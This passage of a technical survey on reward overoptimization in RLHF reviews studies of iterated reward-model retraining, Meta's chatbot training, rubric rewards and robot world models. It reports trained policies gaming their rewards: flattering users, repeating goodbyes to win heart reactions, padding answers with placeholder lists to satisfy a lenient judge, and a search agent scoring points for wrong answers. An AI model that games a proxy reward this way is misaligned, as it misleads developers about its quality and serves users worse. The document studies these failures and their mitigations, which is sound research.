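| Full method, two reward models | 68.6% |
| Full method, three reward models | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference produced about two thirds of the improvement without any change to the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001, because extreme weights make the fit unstable. This makes the correction much weaker than the formula suggests: a comparison whose answers have become e^100 times less likely keeps about 90% of its weight. The method works, but the experiment is only modest evidence that it works by correcting the reward model.

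The win rate reached 74.4% with four reward models and 74.9% with five, so the gains had nearly stopped. Retraining more often made the results worse, contrary to what the βd log k formula would suggest, probably because PPO's value network has to relearn to predict rewards after each change of reward model and guides the policy poorly until it does.

### Training both models together

Other methods update the reward model at every step. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics problems with known answers. A reward model scored each solution against the known answer, and the policy trained on those scores. A rule-based checker then picked out a correct solution, a language model rewrote it to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model learned to score the correct version above the wrong one. In a preliminary test, the checker missed 37% of correct solutions, but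 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, which made it a reliable source of positive examples.

A 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 38.5% accuracy on five benchmarks before training. Its average fell to 24.8% with a fixed reward model and rose to 42.7% with joint training. In a run with a Qwen model, the fixed reward model failed around step 120, when the training reward jumped to nearly 1 and accuracy collapsed. With joint training, the reward stayed near 0.5.

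The updated reward model's accuracy on a standard test stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout training, so the updates evidently fixed exploitable errors that the test did not cover. However, training on the checker alone reached 42.2%, only half a point below joint training. Joint training also requires a checker, which most preference tasks lack.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update the reward model without a checker or new labels. The reward model also receives the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy predicts its next word. After each policy update, the method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains a small part of the reward model on the pair.

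Labeling new outputs with the reward model's own scores is circular, because an answer it overrates will be labeled the winner. When the researchers updated only the scoring layer this way, without the hidden states, an 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 29.5% to 32.0%, but a smaller model's win rate on summaries fell from 75.2% to 67.0%. With the hidden states, the win rates were 35.6% on the chat benchmark and 81.0% on summaries. The hidden states evidently carry useful information, but nothing in the procedure would correct a preference for flattery.

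Later methods differ mainly in when they update and what they learn from. At each iteration, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates its reward model on the examples that have human feedback, then scores the rest. *EvoRS* (2026) reconsiders the whole scoring system after a set number of policy updates, using the policy's recent outputs. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) improves the grading criteria once rewards have stayed saturated, and stops when this no longer helps. In a test with real robots in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), an updated reward model did better than a fixed one with the same amount of data.

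### Delay, instability and shared errors

Collecting human labels takes time, and a policy that keeps training in the meantime moves away from the outputs people are judging. Bai and colleagues updated their models with new human feedback about once a week. If a policy was 20 nats from its starting point when sampled and trains for as many steps again, it will be at about 80 nats when the new reward model arrives. Pausing training avoids this but leaves expensive hardware idle. Pooling labels from all rounds also makes each round of reward-model training longer than the last.

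Repeated retraining may never produce a stable reward model. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining it on the policy's outputs would leave it unchanged. Known proofs that retraining converges to a stable model require that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs, which PPO does not guarantee. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also notes that optimizing a policy against a changing reward model complicates convergence.

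Retraining can entrench an error. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) points out that the policy's outputs determine what the next reward model learns, but ordinary training ignores this influence. In the paper's simulations, the policy first approached the best output and then drifted away, despite constant retraining with correct labels. This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true objective, and a larger reward model often helped considerably.

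Their correction adjusts each answer's score by the change expected from retraining, so an answer whose score is expected to fall earns less reward. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the correction won 63% of decided comparisons against ordinary iterated training when it had access to the labeler's true preferences. When it had to be estimated from the last two reward models, it won 55%, and nearly half of all comparisons were ties. The test showed that the correction improved on ordinary retraining, but not that ordinary retraining had collapsed in the language model.

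New labels also repeat the labelers' mistakes. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), GPT-4.1 ranked new answers in each round, and the researchers retrained the reward model on the pooled rankings. An unwanted bias in the policy grew as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. Retraining largely suppressed the bias only in the fifth round, and the policy's win rate then improved less.

Collecting more rounds of labels does not correct a mistake that every labeler makes. If people reward flattery in the first round, they will probably reward it in the fourth, and experiments with gold models cannot detect this. The problem may also grow during training. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. If those judgments had been used in another round, the next reward model would have learned from worse labels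 than the first.

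## Does data from real users or real robots delay saturation?

Data from real users or robots can probably delay saturation, but none of the studies described here measures the delay directly. Real use gives developers a steady supply of situations in which the current policy does badly. This helps most when someone checks the outcome, such as whether a robot's grasp held. Rewarding users' reactions, such as hearts and thumbs-up, has worked less well, because policies can learn to win the reaction without giving better answers.

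### What real-world data can change

Data from real use can differ from laboratory data in three ways:

- Prompts: users ask about things that researchers and annotators would not think of.
- Freshness: the outputs under judgment come from the policy now in use and not from an older one.
- Judgment: a user's reaction, or a robot's success or failure, replaces the choice of a paid annotator.

A company that trains on live traffic usually changes several things at once, such as the freshness of the outputs and the number of comparisons, so an improvement doesn't show which change caused it. Retraining on fresh outputs with simulated labelers also helped, so that benefit doesn't require real users. Collecting more comparisons is unlikely to help much by itself, because true reward rises only slowly with their number.

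A decisive test would train copies of one policy against two reward models, one fitted to laboratory data and the other to the same number of labels from real use. Both runs would continue past their peaks in true quality, and the same independent judges would rate checkpoints from each. If the run using real data peaked later, that would show that the data had delayed saturation, and a higher peak would show that the policy had also become better. Further runs that changed only the prompts, only the outputs or only the judgments would show which of these differences mattered. The judges would have to measure something other than the reaction used for training, because otherwise the reward model trained on it would have an unfair advantage.

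None of the studies below runs this test, though an experiment at Meta comes fairly close.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and produced 15 versions. The first seven preceded the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight were deployed between August 2024 and April 2025.

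Each new version came from a cycle like iterated RLHF, using recent conversations with users and internal testers. Trained annotators chose the more engaging reply in each pair, and each new reward model learned from both the old and new choices.

Each release went through a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic going to the new model and 10% to the old one. Engagement breadth measured how regularly people used the characters during the week, and engagement depth measured how much active users used them. Seven of the eight releases improved both measures. Version 14, for example, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. If each release had been equally likely to help or hurt, the chance of at least seven successes would have been about 3.5%.

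Repeated retraining on live traffic can therefore keep producing gains for many rounds, but better reward models don't account for all of them. Adding image generation in version 9 raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model, and Nie and colleagues note that model updates explain only part of the growth in engagement over the whole period. Meta had no parallel series of versions trained on laboratory data, so the results don't show that real traffic worked better.

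The reward models went out of date quickly. The table shows their accuracy on each new batch of comparisons before and after the developers added that batch to the training data. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. Annotators judged the last reply in an existing conversation for static comparisons and chatted with the model themselves for interactive ones.

| New batch (2024) | Static, before | Static, after | Interactive, before | Interactive, after |
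|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

On interactive conversations, a reward model only a month or so old was little better than chance. New comparisons mostly improved the reward model's accuracy in new situations. On the September static batch, its accuracy rose only from 72.5% to 74.2% after three more batches. This suggests that fresh data helps more than additional old data, but the batches may have differed in their prompts as well as their outputs, so the table doesn't show whether new prompts or new outputs mattered.

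### Fresh prompts and inherited habits

Meta's experiment closest to the decisive test changed only the prompts. Meta used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth than the other.

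This is good evidence that recent prompts help, but the test compared new data with old data, not real data with laboratory data. It also compared two finished models, so it doesn't show whether recent prompts moved the peak to a later step or made training more productive from the start.

In a chat, the prompt includes the model's own earlier replies, so recent conversations contain the current policy's habits, including bad ones, and training can amplify them. When the developers removed all emojis from the reward model's input, the policy's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy was copying the style of the conversation so far. The reward model might also have given higher scores to a cheerful tone that tends to come with emojis, which removing the emojis from its input would not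 prevent. Removing a bad habit from the reward model's input may therefore not remove it from the policy's replies, and the developers now clean the training prompts too.

### Version 12 and the limit on win rates

Version 12 was the one failure among the eight releases. Its engagement breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and its depth fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model scored its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic. Successful versions had typically had win rates between 50% and 65%. On internal traffic, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%, so by that measure it was worse than its predecessor.

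The developers concluded that the policy had overfitted the reward signal from user traffic. Disagreement between two reward signals had exposed the same kind of problem in Anthropic's split-data experiment. Here, an A/B test confirmed that actual use had declined. Emoji use also rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, but version 11 raised engagement depth by 18.2%, so emojis alone can't explain the failure.

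Meta's developers now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. If the new replies all had the same lead over the old ones, the Bradley–Terry formula would convert these win rates to leads as follows:

lead = log(win rate / (1 − win rate))

A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.41 points, 65% to 0.62, and version 12's 70.7% to 0.88. The limit is therefore a form of early stopping, which ends each round after a modest gain in proxy reward and leaves further gains to the next reward model. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. The threshold is based on one failure and a few successes, so the same number may not work for other developers.

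### Why user reactions play a supporting role

Meta still relied mainly on annotators' preferences for its reward, even though it had far more data on user behavior. Its developers trained classifiers to predict several user reactions, including whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a reply a thumbs-up. In the end they used only these two classifiers, and only to help choose good replies for the policy to imitate. They could control the quality and mix of annotators' comparisons, whereas user reactions remained noisy after extensive filtering.

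Some of the errors were systematic, which made them easier for a policy to exploit:

- Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so the classifier favored long answers over questions.
- Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between activities, such as romantic role-playing and image generation, so a classifier could predict a reaction from the activity without judging the reply.
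- The classifiers gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Asking someone to compare two replies to the same message avoids much of this, because the user, the activity and the moment are the same for both, which isn't true of thumbs-up ratings on single replies. Some of these biases are harmless during reinforcement learning, since a bonus that depends only on the conversation raises the score of every candidate reply equally. They become harmful when a reply can change what kind of conversation this appears to be, for example by saying goodbye and making an ordinary turn look like an ending.

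### Training on "Love" reactions

Another team at Meta saw this happen when it put user reactions directly into the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. These labels cost nothing to collect, but they are scarce, because only about 0.1% of replies get one. The training set held a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, and at the usual rate it takes about 100 million replies to collect that many.

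The classifier predicted hearts well before anyone optimized against it. Across ten earlier models that had not been trained to earn hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users actually gave them. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for around 10,000 steps, with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts. They compared the finished models in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per model.

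| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, and both models trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the worst cases, the model trained with the highest weight on hearts kept saying goodbye while the user typed gibberish. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, because people tend to give hearts when a conversation ends.

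The goodbyes were probably a symptom of the problem, not the main source of the extra hearts. The 28% increase was 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, while about 2,080 more replies per 100,000 contained "bye." If each of those replies was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would add only about two hearts. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone, which are harder to detect by searching for a phrase.

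This differs from the failure of version 12, where the reward model predicted an improvement that didn't appear in users' behavior. Here, the classifier correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but the replies became less helpful. Training such a classifier on more hearts would improve its predictions of hearts, but it wouldn't make hearts a better measure of helpfulness. The size of the loss in helpfulness is uncertain because the helpfulness score comes from another reward model.

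### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

The update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The A/B tests offered little protection because they depended on users' immediate preferences, as the new reward did. Nie and colleagues connect the episode to their finding about thumbs-up ratings at the end of conversations.

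### Learning from what users write next

A user's next message can contain more information than a heart reaction, especially when it points out a mistake. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built reward models from such messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model sorted each follow-up into one of five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. In a preliminary sample of 10,000 follow-ups, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive. The researchers relabeled some neutral follow-ups as implicit approval and discarded the rest, which left 186,000 labeled replies.

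The variety of users mattered as well as the number of labels. The researchers built pairs of datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the reward models trained on more users were consistently more accurate. This is some of the clearest evidence that real-world data has an advantage, because a laboratory can hire only so many annotators. But a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark only weakly predicts how long it can be optimized against before true quality stops improving.

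Even a few mistaken labels made a large difference. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, which made refusals look like bad answers. The researchers found and corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. For a 4-billion-parameter reward model, this raised accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on requests that the chatbot should refuse, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests that the chatbot should answer. The correction partly replaced a bias against refusing with a bias toward it.

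Peng and colleagues then used their 8-billion-parameter reward model to train a policy of the same size on 20,000 prompts. They trained it with online DPO, in which the policy writes new answers during training and learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The policy's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. The two reward models had different base models and training methods, so the difference may not come from the data. When the researchers used answers collected before training, the score reached only 58.6 with their reward model. Generating new answers during training therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the source of the labels.

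The researchers did not use the reward model for full reinforcement learning, citing the cost and the difficulty of keeping training stable. The experiment therefore shows that labels from real conversations can improve a policy, but not how long they would keep improving it.

### Engagement as a proxy

Engagement reflects users' observable behavior more closely than an annotator's choice does, but it is still a proxy. A person may use a chatbot more because it is helpful or entertaining, or because it is hard to stop using. Seven-day tests cannot distinguish these reasons well, and they would miss harm that takes months to appear.

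Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. New users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The analysis controlled for some differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent on the first day. But people who already like a product may both give more hearts and return more often, so making the chatbot's replies more lovable would not necessarily make users return.

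Training for hearts thus assumes that the classifier predicts hearts, that hearts lead to continued use, and that continued use reflects a benefit to the user. The A/B test confirmed only the first assumption for the trained models. The CharacterFlywheel A/B tests measured engagement itself, so they could show whether the reward model helped meet the company's stated goal, but not whether meeting that goal benefited users.

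Optimizing for engagement can also weaken other abilities. Version 7, the last before the public launch, scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from. On a programming benchmark it scored 66.6%, down from 86.0%. These losses could come from any part of the training and may matter little in a chatbot meant for entertainment, but a seven-day engagement test would probably not reveal them.

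### Robots that practice in predicted video

Robot researchers have a more direct measure of the true objective, because they can see whether a robot completed its task. But real attempts are slow, and someone has to put the objects back after each one. Many researchers therefore train the policy inside a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the video a robot's cameras would record for a given series of actions. The policy chooses an action based on a predicted image, the world model predicts what happens next, and the cycle repeats. A separate success classifier then labels the predicted video as a success or failure.

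The classifier's output is the proxy reward, and success on the real robot is the true objective. Either the world model or the classifier can cause an error. The world model might show an object rising with the gripper after a grasp that would have missed, and even a perfect classifier would then reward the wrong actions. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning encourages a policy to exploit such errors, and that the policy's actions can also drift away from those the world model was trained on.

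World models often overpredict success because they are trained mainly on demonstrations, in which a skilled operator usually succeeds. The policy's own attempts include the missed grasps and dropped objects that the demonstrations lack.

### How real attempts change the predictions

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much such attempts help. Their robot arm stacked blocks, opened books, erased marks, scooped snacks and drew circles. They replayed real actions in the world model and checked 50 clips of the robot touching or moving something. On the real robot, 30 of these interactions had succeeded and 20 had failed.

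| World model's training data | Successes predicted correctly | Failures wrongly predicted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| Demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

Adding the real attempts made the world model predict failure for a few attempts that succeeded, but almost eliminated false predictions of success. For a policy that succeeds half the time, these error rates imply that about 37% of the first world model's predicted successes would be false, compared with about 5% of the second's. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 20 failures, but an improvement this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

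In each of two rounds, Guo and colleagues collected 50 real attempts per type of task, retrained the world model, and used it to generate 500 predicted attempts per task. They trained the policy to imitate the successful attempts, both real and predicted. The policy's success rate on the real robot rose by 39.2 percentage points. Predicted attempts accounted for 11.6 of those points, which implies that imitating only the successful real attempts would have achieved most of the gain without a world model.

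*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) went further and updated the world model while the robot was learning. Adding real attempts to the demonstrations improved the predicted video by 19.4 decibels on a standard measure of pixel error, equivalent to an 87-fold fall in the average squared error. This measure is less useful than Guo and colleagues' count of false successes, because a video can match reality in nearly every pixel and still show the wrong outcome at the point of contact.

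Across five tasks, Xue and colleagues' method succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 56% for a method trained only on the real robot, and it needed 59% fewer training steps. Both methods learned from real attempts, so the comparison shows the value of adding predicted video to real data, not the value of adding real data to predicted video. The researchers also limit how much the policy learns from predicted video while it is still uncertain how to act, because errors in the video can make the policy overestimate the value of bad actions.

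The benefit of real robot data also depends on how the world model is trained on it. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two world models on the same 80 real attempts per task. They trained one in the usual way, mainly to reproduce the video. For the other, they added a network that compared whole predicted sequences with real ones after the same actions, using features that track how a scene changes more than how it looks. The starting policy succeeded in 31% of trials on the real robot. Reinforcement learning in the first world model raised this to 39%, and in the second to 51%. Each policy had 200 trials, and a difference as large as the 12 points between the trained policies would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.016). Since both world models had the same real data, the difference must come from how they were trained.

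Broad experience from outside a task can replace some real attempts at the task itself. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on varied play, in which a robot handles objects without a set task. They then used it for new tasks, with three demonstrations of each to prepare the policy. To catch false successes, they predicted every apparently successful attempt a second time with different random noise, and discarded it if the second video showed a failure. Reinforcement learning in this world model raised the success rate on real robots by 21.7 percentage points. Similarly, a wider range of users improved the reward models in WildReward.

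| Study | Real data for the world model | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 50 attempts per type of task in each of two rounds | Up 39.2 points |
| Xue and colleagues | Demonstrations and attempts made during training | 82%, against 56% without predicted video |
| Liu and colleagues | 80 attempts per task | 31% before, 51% after |
| Wang and colleagues | Play unrelated to the tasks | Up 21.7 points |

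The gains are not comparable between rows, since the tasks, robots and starting policies all differed.

### Does the agreement last as the policy changes?

A world model that is accurate for the starting policy can be wrong for the trained one. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar situations in a simulator, where they could check the true outcome of every attempt. They kept the policy fixed and moved a bowl outside the range of positions in the world model's training data. The policy's actual success rate fell from 68% to 0%. The ordinary world model predicted a fall from 60% to 36%, while the improved one predicted a fall from 64% to 4%. On a second task, the actual rate fell from 84% to 68%, and the ordinary world model again overestimated success at the new positions, by 20 points.

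They also checked whether the proxy became less reliable during reinforcement learning. After 0, 25 and 50 rounds, they replayed the policy's actions in the simulator and compared the true outcomes with the rewards it had received in the world model. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, averaged over successes and failures. The score rose from 70.0% to 86.2% with the improved world model and from 63.4% to 80.3% with the ordinary one. Overoptimization would normally lower agreement, so neither run showed signs of it by round 50. The result covers one task and one random seed, and the policy might still have learned to exploit errors in a longer run.

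Liu and colleagues kept the world model fixed and acknowledge that a changing policy may move beyond the data the model was trained on. The method that Zhou and colleagues extend addresses this by pausing to run the improved policy on the real robot, then using a limited number of new attempts to retrain the world model before continuing. This is similar to retraining a reward model on fresh outputs, with the advantage that each new label records what actually happened. But if the labels record only success or failure, the policy won't learn to avoid handling objects roughly or working slowly unless the researchers count those as failures.

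## Do rubrics and automatic checks saturate too?

Rubric rewards saturate much as learned reward models do. Automatic checks are more durable, but a policy can still exploit faulty tests and neglect qualities that no test measures.

Verifiable rewards include checking whether a robot completed its task, comparing a mathematical answer with a known one, and running a program's tests. These checks apply the same rule to every output, so, unlike a reward model, they have no training comparisons for the policy to move away from. They also take little compute and need no human labels. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards to train R1 on reasoning tasks for thousands of steps. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, pass rates kept rising with computing power until they approached a ceiling.

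Most requests to a chatbot have no known answer. For these, many trainers now use rubric rewards. A language model, called the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion on a written list, and the reward is

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose a medical rubric gives 4 points for the right diagnosis, 4 for recognizing an emergency and 2 for mentioning the usual treatment. An answer that misses only the diagnosis gets 6 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.6. Trainers can read and correct these criteria, which they can't do with a reward model's weights. If the judge applies the criteria correctly, length and warmth don't raise the score unless a criterion rewards them.

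### Medical and science rubrics over 600 steps

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric rewards stay reliable under long training. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on prompts from other datasets. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers, with GPT-4o mini's score as the proxy reward and Claude's as the gold reward. Claude, the stronger judge, cost at least 20 times as much per word, which was too expensive for grading every training answer.

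On the medical test, the gold and proxy scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On the science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Generosity alone in a judge would raise all the proxy scores by a similar amount, but it wouldn't make the gold score fall. The answers also got visibly worse. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. The cheaper judge's errors were nearly all in the policy's favor. Late in the medical run, about 40% of all criteria passed the cheaper judge but failed the stronger one, while the opposite error never affected more than about 3%.

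Both judges graded against the same test rubrics, so the gap between their scores measures the cheaper judge's mistakes, not the effect of criteria missing from the rubrics. Any harm from missing criteria would be additional. The reward on the training prompts averaged 98% between steps 400 and 600, which left little room for improvement. The policy could still keep changing, because GRPO's rescaling magnifies small differences in reward.

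### Hiding part of the rubric

The researchers propose rubric dropout, which leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step. With ten criteria and a dropout rate of 50%, five count toward the reward at one step and a different five may count at the next. The same five apply to all 16 answers to a prompt, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging.

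To see why this might help, let a_k be an answer's weighted lead over the group average on criterion k. If training hides each criterion independently with probability f, the answer's total lead has

average = (1 − f) · (sum of a_k)

variance = f(1 − f) · (sum of a_k²)

Suppose f is 0.5 and two answers each lead by one point in total, one through a single criterion and the other through ten criteria worth 0.1 each. Under dropout, both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore produces a noisier learning signal than a broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this noise makes the policy learn the trick more slowly.

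GRPO's rescaling probably strengthens the effect of hiding criteria. If the answers in a group differ on only one criterion, hiding it makes their rewards equal and their advantages zero, so a trick that exploits that criterion isn't reinforced at that step. An answer that leads on ten criteria still leads when five of them are hidden, and its rescaled advantage hardly changes.

The table gives gold scores at each model size. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

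| Test and model size | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout made the decline smaller but did not prevent it. In the 8-billion-parameter science runs, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have worked better than using dropout and training past the peak, so dropout helps most when looking for the peak is impractical. Dropout's advantage persisted when the researchers extended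 the 8-billion-parameter runs to two passes through the data. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

The gains came mainly from criteria about substance. At 50% dropout, the largest policy met 44.0% of the medical criteria on awareness of context, compared with 31.3% without dropout. But a dropout rate of 60% did slightly worse than no dropout on the medical test. A different method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most, also did slightly worse than no dropout on that test. Its late gold score was 27.0%, perhaps because it increased the pressure on criteria that the policy was already learning to exploit.

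Rubrics often state the same requirement in several criteria, which makes dropout less effective. If there are three such criteria, hiding each independently with probability 0.5 removes the requirement only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It beat ordinary dropout on both tests at every model size.

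### Rubrics that separate the best answers

A rubric can also fail because good and excellent answers both meet every criterion. *Chasing the Tail* shows why this matters by studying reward models that put answers in the wrong order. Let an answer's true quality be its rank among the starting policy's answers, from 0 to 1, and suppose the proxy scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β then has an average true quality of

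win rate = ∫ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where q(u) is the true quality of an answer with proxy score u, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The average equals the win rate against the starting policy. The factor e^(u/β) gives most of the weight to high proxy scores. The KL divergence depends only on β, so reward models with different errors can be compared at the same distance. The table applies the formula to three invented reward models.

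| Reward model | Win rate at 0.65 nats | At 1.3 nats | At 2.9 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| Reverses the order of the worst half | 79% | 90% | 98% |
| Reverses the order of the best half | 63% | 60% | 52% |

Errors among the worst answers soon stop mattering, while errors among the best produce the familiar rise and then fall.

Excellent answers are rare in the starting policy's output, so the researchers took them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt. The researchers then scored a pool of answers and had GPT-4.1 add or sharpen criteria to distinguish the top two. Repeating this step focuses the rubric on smaller and smaller differences among the best answers. A conventional reward model trained on the same answers might learn the stronger models' style instead.

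They then trained an 8-billion-parameter base model with GRPO and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B. On health prompts, the trained model's win rate was 21.7% with the initial rubrics, 22.4% after refinement with one pair of good answers, 26.5% with one pair of excellent answers, and 34.4% with four varied pairs of excellent answers. Between the initial and fully refined rubrics, the win rate rose from 31.3% to 39.7% on general prompts and from 37.2% to 49.6% on finance prompts. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. But the score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

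These rubrics stay fixed once training begins, so the policy may still reach answers whose quality they can't distinguish. *CARE* (2026) instead revises its rubrics during training. At each step, it compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer and uses any real difference in quality to add or sharpen a criterion. This resembles retraining a reward model on fresh outputs, and it depends on whether the model that writes the criteria can identify what is wrong with the top answer.

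### Judges that reason before scoring

Some trainers have the judge write out an analysis before it gives a verdict. This lets it work through a calculation or compare an answer with a reference step by step, so it should catch errors that a quick score would miss. But writing an analysis can't supply information the judge lacks. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward model never received the passage. A judge in the same position could assess only how plausible each argument sounded, however long its analysis.

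A judge's lead on validation data may also shrink once a policy trains against it, because the validation answers come from before training. Results can even reverse. In the creative-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the specially trained judge eventually produced the worse policy, although the experiment tested the effect of training the judge, not the effect of reasoning. A validation test before the run could not have revealed this, so a brief trial run is a better test for judges, as it is for reward models.

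### How a search agent earned points for wrong answers

Even a reward built around known answers can fail when trainers add other points to it. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using a reward with five parts:

- F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one
- a bonus for grounding, the overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages
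- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeated queries
- a penalty for malformed search commands

The reward and the accuracy rose together at first, and average exact-match accuracy on held-out questions was 26.8% at step 500. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The agent looked well behaved, with a grounding score of about 88% and roughly one search per question. The run collapsed at step 1,302 as answers grew until the length limit cut them off. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

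This happened because the agent could earn each part of the reward separately. For example, a wrong answer with 0.4 points for grounding and tidy searching gets a higher reward than a partly correct answer with an F1 of 0.3 and no other points. On a hard question, all the sampled answers may have an F1 of zero, so only the behavior points separate them. Because standard GRPO rescales rewards within each group, reducing the weight of those points would not reduce the advantages in such a group. This supports Verma's conclusion that adjusting the weights would not have fixed the problem.

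The solution was to make the behavior points depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (behavior points)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The multiplier F1 · σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. In the example, the wrong answer now gets a reward of 0 and the partly correct one still gets 0.3. If every answer to a question is wrong, they all get 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question, so the method needs a policy that is at least partly right some of the time.

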